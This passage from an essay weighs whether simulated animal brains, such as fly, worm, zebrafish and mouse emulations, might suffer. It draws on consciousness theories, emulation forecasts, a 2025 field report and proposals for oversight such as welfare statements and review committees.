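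An uploading advocate who accepted integrated information theory could develop the animal emulations on ordinary computers, where the theory implies they would not feel pain, and run the finished human upload on neuromorphic hardware, where it implies the upload would be conscious. This plan is coherent, but it depends on a disputed theory and on machines that nobody has built at the scale of a human brain. Its supporters would also have to avoid testing animal emulations on the neuromorphic hardware, or treat those emulations as able to suffer.

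Most advocates are functionalists, but few can be certain that functionalism is true. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 even Chalmers argued for only about 25 per cent confidence that AI systems would be conscious within a decade. That figure also depends on what engineers build in the meantime, so it is not his probability for functionalism. A functionalist with doubts may reasonably discount the risk of suffering by the chance that functionalism is false.

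The table shows how this works for a perfect copy of a mouse in pain, assuming that living mice feel pain and that the three views are the only possibilities. The probabilities are invented.

| View | Probability that it is true | Copy on an ordinary computer | Copy on fully neuromorphic hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 0.70 | Feels the pain | Feels the pain |
| Integrated information theory | 0.15 | Does not | Feels the pain |
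| Biological naturalism | 0.15 | Does not | Does not |
| Total chance that the copy feels the pain | | 0.70 | 0.85 |

With these numbers, an experiment on ten perfect copies run on an ordinary computer is as bad, in expectation, as the same experiment on seven living mice. This 30 per cent discount is far too small to justify ignoring the copies. A functionalist who discounts further for what today's models leave out is relying on the argument from crudeness, not the storm argument.

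On these numbers, 0.70 is also the chance that a perfect upload of the advocate, run on an ordinary computer, would feel anything like the person it copied. Someone who reduced the mouse's chance to 1 in 1,000 through doubts about functionalism alone would have to accept a chance no higher than that for the upload.

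## Decades away, or someone else's question: forecasts and the 2025 field report

Many people who build or discuss emulations say that any emulation able to suffer is decades away, or that someone else should decide the matter. They make no claim about whether software can feel. Neither answer depends on a theory of the mind, so an advocate of uploading can give both without contradiction, but they can still be poor reasons for ignoring the risk.

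### Larson's two decades

Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told Harvard Political Review that a virtual fly was about two decades away, unless funding rose massively or someone made a spectacular breakthrough. The figure is the reporter's paraphrase. Larson was allowing time for researchers to draw the fly's wiring diagram, collect the biological data and develop the modelling techniques. His forecast covered only the technical work. The reporter, not Larson, concluded from this and similar remarks that "there will be plenty of time to hash out the details" of the ethics.

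The article is undated, but OpenWorm began in 2011, so the two decades cannot end before 2031. Researchers have already finished the fly brain's wiring diagram. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly that work sped up. In 2018, tracing one fly neuron took a team an average of 11.2 hours of human labour. At that speed, tracing the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons would have taken 1.6 million hours. Better tracing software cut the human work to about 19 minutes of checking per neuron for the FlyWire team, or some 44,000 hours in all. Larson had made an exception for breakthroughs, and this speedup may count as one.

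The biological data have come more slowly. Air-filled tubes in the fly's brain distort the light that microscopes rely on, so nobody can yet record all its neurons individually. The 2024 fly model does without these data by giving every neuron the same electrical behaviour. Kenneth Hayworth, who wants uploading to succeed, said after Eon's announcement that a real fly upload was still years or decades away. Larson's guess still looks reasonable if he meant a faithful copy, but a model that predicts some of what a fly does appeared in 2024, at least seven years earlier than he guessed.

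A model might feel something before it is a faithful copy, so anyone who waits for a true virtual fly before thinking about suffering could start too late.

Jeff Lichtman, the Harvard neurobiologist, told the same reporter that a human wiring diagram would take millions of petabytes of data. Zanichelli and colleagues have since reached a similar figure, 2 to 2.8 million petabytes. But they also report a method that compresses brain images by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing, which could reduce the total to about 20,000 petabytes.

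### Sandberg's 50 per cent by 2064

In the best-known forecast for human beings, Sandberg gave whole brain emulation a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2064, according to the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* (2022). Sandberg made the estimate in a 2014 working paper with a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen assumptions and counts how often each result occurs.

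A forecast for people says little about when animals will be emulated, except that the animals should come first. Let H be the year of the first human emulation and M the year of the first mouse emulation. If researchers have to emulate a mouse before they can emulate a person, M is never later than H, so

P(M ≤ 2064) ≥ P(H ≤ 2064) = 0.5.

Sandberg's number therefore sets a minimum probability for a mouse emulation, but no maximum. Someone could accept it and still believe that a mouse emulation is 90 per cent likely by 2040. A cruder model that feels something might arrive even sooner, and the forecast doesn't rule out that one is already running.

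Mandelbaum is sceptical about the date because a mind may depend on the brain's chemistry as well as its wiring. Copying the wiring alone seems feasible to him, though very difficult. He thinks a copy accurate to the molecule will still be out of reach in 2064.

He argues that the timing of human emulation and the risk of suffering both depend on how much detail a mind needs. If it needs very fine detail, human emulation will come late, and today's simple models probably feel nothing. If a connectome and fairly simple neurons are nearly enough, uploads could come much sooner, but today's connectome models are also more likely to have experiences. Anyone who expects uploads soon for that reason should also expect the risk of suffering soon.

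### What the field had reached by 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report to measure progress since the 2008 Roadmap. They estimate that researchers can now record about a hundred times as much neural activity at once as in 2008. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The table shows the state of the field in September 2025.

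| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | A major obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | About ten whole-brain or similar maps | About half | Few measurements of how single neurons behave |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80 per cent | Rapid growth leaves little time for experiments |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Most of the brain, but without separating every cell | Air-filled tubes spoil the images |
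| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million | Size and cost |

Researchers are still far from emulating even a worm's brain. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 time steps ahead. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. To predict nine times as far ahead, 180 steps or a couple of minutes, the team would need almost five doublings, since 1.57^4.9 is about 9. That is roughly 30 times as much data, or recordings from about 8,400 worms.

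The mouse is much harder. One current project aims to image 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain, in five years. Imaging the whole brain in that time would take 40 to 50 advanced electron microscopes working in parallel. At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, tracing the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mouse neurons are larger and more complicated. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a full mouse programme to cost from $100 million into the billion-dollar range. Even with $1 billion for tracing alone, the price would have to fall to about $14 per neuron.

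Money would not remove every obstacle. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. Modellers would have to infer the behaviour of deeper neurons from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

Running the finished model would be comparatively easy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain built from simple neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory. A single recent graphics processor can do the arithmetic fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven of them. The estimate leaves out the time processors spend exchanging data, which could be a serious bottleneck. Even so, most of the delay comes before the first emulation is built, so regulators might have decades to prepare for an emulated mouse but only months between its completion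 and its use in many laboratories.

### The zebrafish and the plan for small animals

The zebrafish larva may be the next animal whose emulation raises the question of suffering. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected its first complete wiring diagram within one to two years. Larvae can learn to avoid places associated with electric shocks, so a faithful copy would have to learn from harm, which the 2024 fly model cannot do. Zebrafish are also vertebrates, so doubts about whether worms and insects feel pain do not automatically apply to them, though some scientists, including Brian Key, deny that fish feel pain.

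The field's strategy also puts small animals first. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend gathering as much detail as possible on worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, then using models of them to find out which details matter before anyone funds work on a mouse. If researchers follow that advice, the most complete emulations of the next few years will be of small animals, however far off human emulation is.

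Several of the suggested projects would remove reasons for thinking that current models cannot suffer. They include a fly brain whose neurons are active without outside stimulation, better data on chemical modulation, and simulated zebrafish with bodies that can hunt and escape. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests that compare how a model and the real animal behave and respond to interference. A thorough test of a fly model would presumably check whether it flees from heat, so the researchers would have to give it the signals that heat produces in a real fly.

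### What distance can justify

Suffering can be decades away only if the models running today do not suffer. A forecast cannot establish this, so the claim has to rest on another argument, usually that present models are too crude. For the fly and mouse models that already exist, the claim is therefore only as strong as the case that each model lacks something suffering requires.

If emulation is still far off, that can justify giving the issue a low priority. Harvard Political Review asked officials at two large American animal charities, the Humane Society and PETA, about simulated animals. Both said that, to their knowledge, their organisations had not considered them. They were open to the idea but planned to concentrate on tests on living animals. That was a sensible use of limited money, even for a charity that believed simulated animals might matter one day, because laboratories were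 hurting living animals at the time.

Giving a risk low priority doesn't mean denying that it exists, and people who agree that brain emulation is far off can draw opposite conclusions about whether to discuss its ethics now. *Can software suffer?*, the release for Sandberg's 2014 paper, acknowledges that scientists may be years away from emulating a human or animal brain, but presents the ethical problems as something to discuss already.

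The middle of a forecast can also be misleading. Suppose that each year brings a 3 per cent chance of the first model able to suffer, and that none exists yet. The most natural summary would be "decades away", since the chance does not reach 50 per cent for about 23 years. Now suppose that workable rules take ten years to make. If people start today, the chance that the model arrives before the rules is

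1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26.

If they wait ten years before starting, the chance of being late rises to 1 − 0.97^20, or about 0.46. Both inputs are invented, but whenever rules are slow to make and the date is uncertain, someone who expects to have decades can still run a substantial risk of being late.

### The price of early rules

Starting early also has drawbacks. Harvard Political Review suggests always giving simulated animals the benefit of the doubt, as PETA does for animals, but warns that this might encourage scientists to keep using live ones. Living mice very probably feel pain, so a rule that protected simulated mice but led researchers to use live ones could easily do more harm than good.

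Whether replacing living mice with simulated ones reduces expected suffering depends on how many are simulated and how likely they are to feel anything. Suppose a laboratory runs an experiment on 2,000 simulated mice instead of 40 living ones, or 50 for each animal spared. If each simulated mouse has less than a 1 in 50 chance of feeling what the living mouse would have felt, the switch reduces expected suffering. Most functionalists would put the chance far below that for a model such as the 2025 mouse cortex. The switch could increase expected suffering if the model were much better, or if a laboratory ran millions of copies because they cost so little.

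Early rules might also protect the wrong things. A hasty regulator might rank simulations by neuron count, which would have put Izhikevich's randomly wired model of 100 billion neurons above every careful model of an animal. The paperwork would also fall on a small group. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Larson offered a reason to expect better rules later. He told Harvard Political Review that the more researchers learn about how neural activity relates to "mental behaviors", the easier a detailed discussion will become. Emulation research could supply some of the missing evidence, for example by showing which circuits a fly needs in order to learn from heat. But if the models used in this research can suffer, some of the harm will happen before the evidence is available.

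Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, argues against waiting for certainty. He imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking. The other says it might only be the wind, so they should go ahead. Bostrom calls this reckless and recommends precautions, especially easy and inexpensive ones. He also wants the discussion to begin while artificial agents are still primitive, because people will need time to work out what treating them well means in practice.

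The example is more alarming than the present situation, because nobody has observed a comparable warning sign in the fly model. But it shows why the burden of a precaution matters as much as the probability of harm. A licensing system for every simulated worm would be expensive and would probably protect nothing. A team could report in an afternoon whether its model receives injury signals, whether it learns from them and how long it ran. The field could adopt that practice now and agree in advance which additions, such as learning from harm in a model with a body, should prompt an outside review. Uncertainty about dates is a much better reason for small steps like these than for strict regulation or silence.

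### "Up to others to decide"

The other common answer is that the question is for someone else to settle. When a user brought up consciousness on OpenWorm's mailing list, Stephen (evidently Stephen Larson) replied that the question was difficult to address directly because nobody had reduced consciousness to specific mechanisms. He said the project would keep comparing its model with living worms, but whether the end product was conscious "will be up to others to decide".

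He described what his project could measure and left open the possibility that the answer is yes. A functionalist could write the same sentence, since declining to judge a model doesn't commit anyone to a view about uploaded people.

The 2025 report has a similarly limited scope. In their preface, Zanichelli and colleagues call it a primarily technical document that does not examine ethical or social considerations, consciousness or the preservation of personality. They also leave out detailed treatment of gene activity and proteins, so they were not singling out ethics. They had contact with people who worry about emulated animals, since they thank both Sandberg and Logan Collins, who had hoped that insect emulation would prompt ethical guidelines.

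The 2008 Roadmap left ethics to future workshops, and its successor, published 17 years later, left ethics out again. The newer report's preface says that future editions might update the chapters as the science progresses, but mentions no plan to add one on welfare. Each decision makes sense for a technical report, but over those 17 years, whole-brain fly models went from a proposal to something that runs on one computer.

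### The case for dividing the work

Modellers have good reasons to leave the judgement to others. A specialist in ion channels has no special training in theories of consciousness and may handle them badly. Modellers also have an interest in the answer. A team that has spent five years on a simulated mouse will not want to be told to stop running it, so an outside judge is more trustworthy. Research on living animals already works partly this way, with committees reviewing the experiments scientists propose.

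But outsiders depend on the builders to describe what they are judging. A philosopher who watches a virtual fly cannot tell whether its dopamine neurons change any connections or only make other cells fire, while someone who built the model can answer immediately. If the builders don't describe the features relevant to suffering, outsiders cannot assess them.

OpenWorm is easier for outsiders to examine than most projects because anyone can read its code and its list of missing features. Examining a project is harder when a company publishes only a video and a summary. Even open code is a poor substitute for an explanation, since few ethicists can read the code for a simulated nervous system.

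The 2025 report nearly provides what outsiders need. Zanichelli and colleagues rate existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, including plasticity, chemical modulation, the detail of each neuron and how long a model can learn. These are many of the features a functionalist would want to check. The fly model has about 91 per cent of the brain's neurons, just enough to pass their 90 per cent threshold for "whole brain", but its fixed connections match the lowest level on their plasticity scale, which they label "pure simulation".

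None of the scales records whether a model has pathways for injury or reward. Two of the report's five authors are Philip Shiu, who built the fly model, and Anton Arkhipov, who helped lead the mouse cortex project. They could say whether their own models have such pathways without taking a position on consciousness. An extra column recording this would give others the facts to make the ethical judgement themselves.

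### Who the others are

Animal research law, the obvious candidate, does not seem to cover these models. Bostrom explains that in the United Kingdom every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods, such as octopuses, needs a licence, and each application must assess costs and benefits. The researchers need personal licences, and the establishment needs its own licence and has an Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body.

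Those rules don't cover worms or flies, even living ones. They cover living mice but not simulated ones, because a simulated mouse is not a living vertebrate. A British laboratory emulating a mouse would therefore need permission for experiments on the animal before its death, including the brain recordings that a good emulation requires. It could then run the copy as often as it liked, in any state, without asking the review body. In the United States, where Eon is based, the federal Animal Welfare Act does not cover invertebrates or even living rats and mice bred for research.

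British researchers must also follow the "three Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine methods to limit suffering. A simulation normally counts as an improvement under the first rule because it spares an animal. This is right if the simulation feels nothing, but the rule gives a review body no reason to check whether it feels anything.

Bostrom suggests that something like the three Rs might guide research on some digital creatures. Refinement carries over fairly easily, as Sandberg's virtual painkillers show. Replacement could mean using a simpler model when it would answer the same question. Reduction is harder to interpret. In animal research it means using fewer animals, but running one model a thousand times might produce a thousand sufferers or none, and the repeat runs take almost no extra resources. Bostrom accepts that digital minds may differ from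 animals in many such ways and that the details need more work.

Committees could review simulations without waiting for new laws. A university could ask its animal review body to look at any vertebrate emulation that has a body and can learn, and a funder could require a short welfare statement as a condition of its grants. Either step would make named people answer the question now left to "others". The licensing system already does this for living animals, and scientists can't pass the question on because they must set out the likely harm before anyone else can judge it.

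### Carboncopies' ethics framework

The Carboncopies Foundation wants brain emulation to succeed and treats ethics as part of the work. Its *Ethics Framework* asks who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing, says people must answer such questions "before, not after, the technology matures", and calls for oversight to be in place before anyone needs it. The foundation develops the framework with its journal club on consciousness, draws on law, philosophy, bioethics and neuroscience, and invites public comment.

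Linssen and Koene, who both work at the foundation, also raise moral status in their paper on fidelity, so researchers can evidently discuss welfare in a technical paper without first solving the problem of consciousness.

The framework's summary is less helpful for early emulations, which will be of worms, flies and fish. It covers the moral status of an emulation that is functionally equivalent to a biological brain, but a simulated fly with fixed synapses is not equivalent to any living brain. The summary does not mention animals, and its other themes (personal identity, fair access to the technology, and safety) are more relevant to a finished human upload.

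More practically, Carboncopies' *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* has a form on which anyone can register an ethical concern, and the foundation promises that a member of its ethics team will review each one. The foundation also announces a neuroethics panel with Sandberg as moderator. In 2017, a user asked OpenWorm's mailing list whether a sentient worm would raise an ethical problem and received no reply. If someone submitted the same question on this form, the ethics team should at least read it.

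Carboncopies can also act on what it learns. Its staff know enough neuroscience to ask a company which signals its virtual animal receives, and their criticism of Eon shows that they will dispute a claim in public. But the foundation has no authority over any laboratory, so if a company declined to answer, the ethics team could publish its objections but could not stop the company from running the model.
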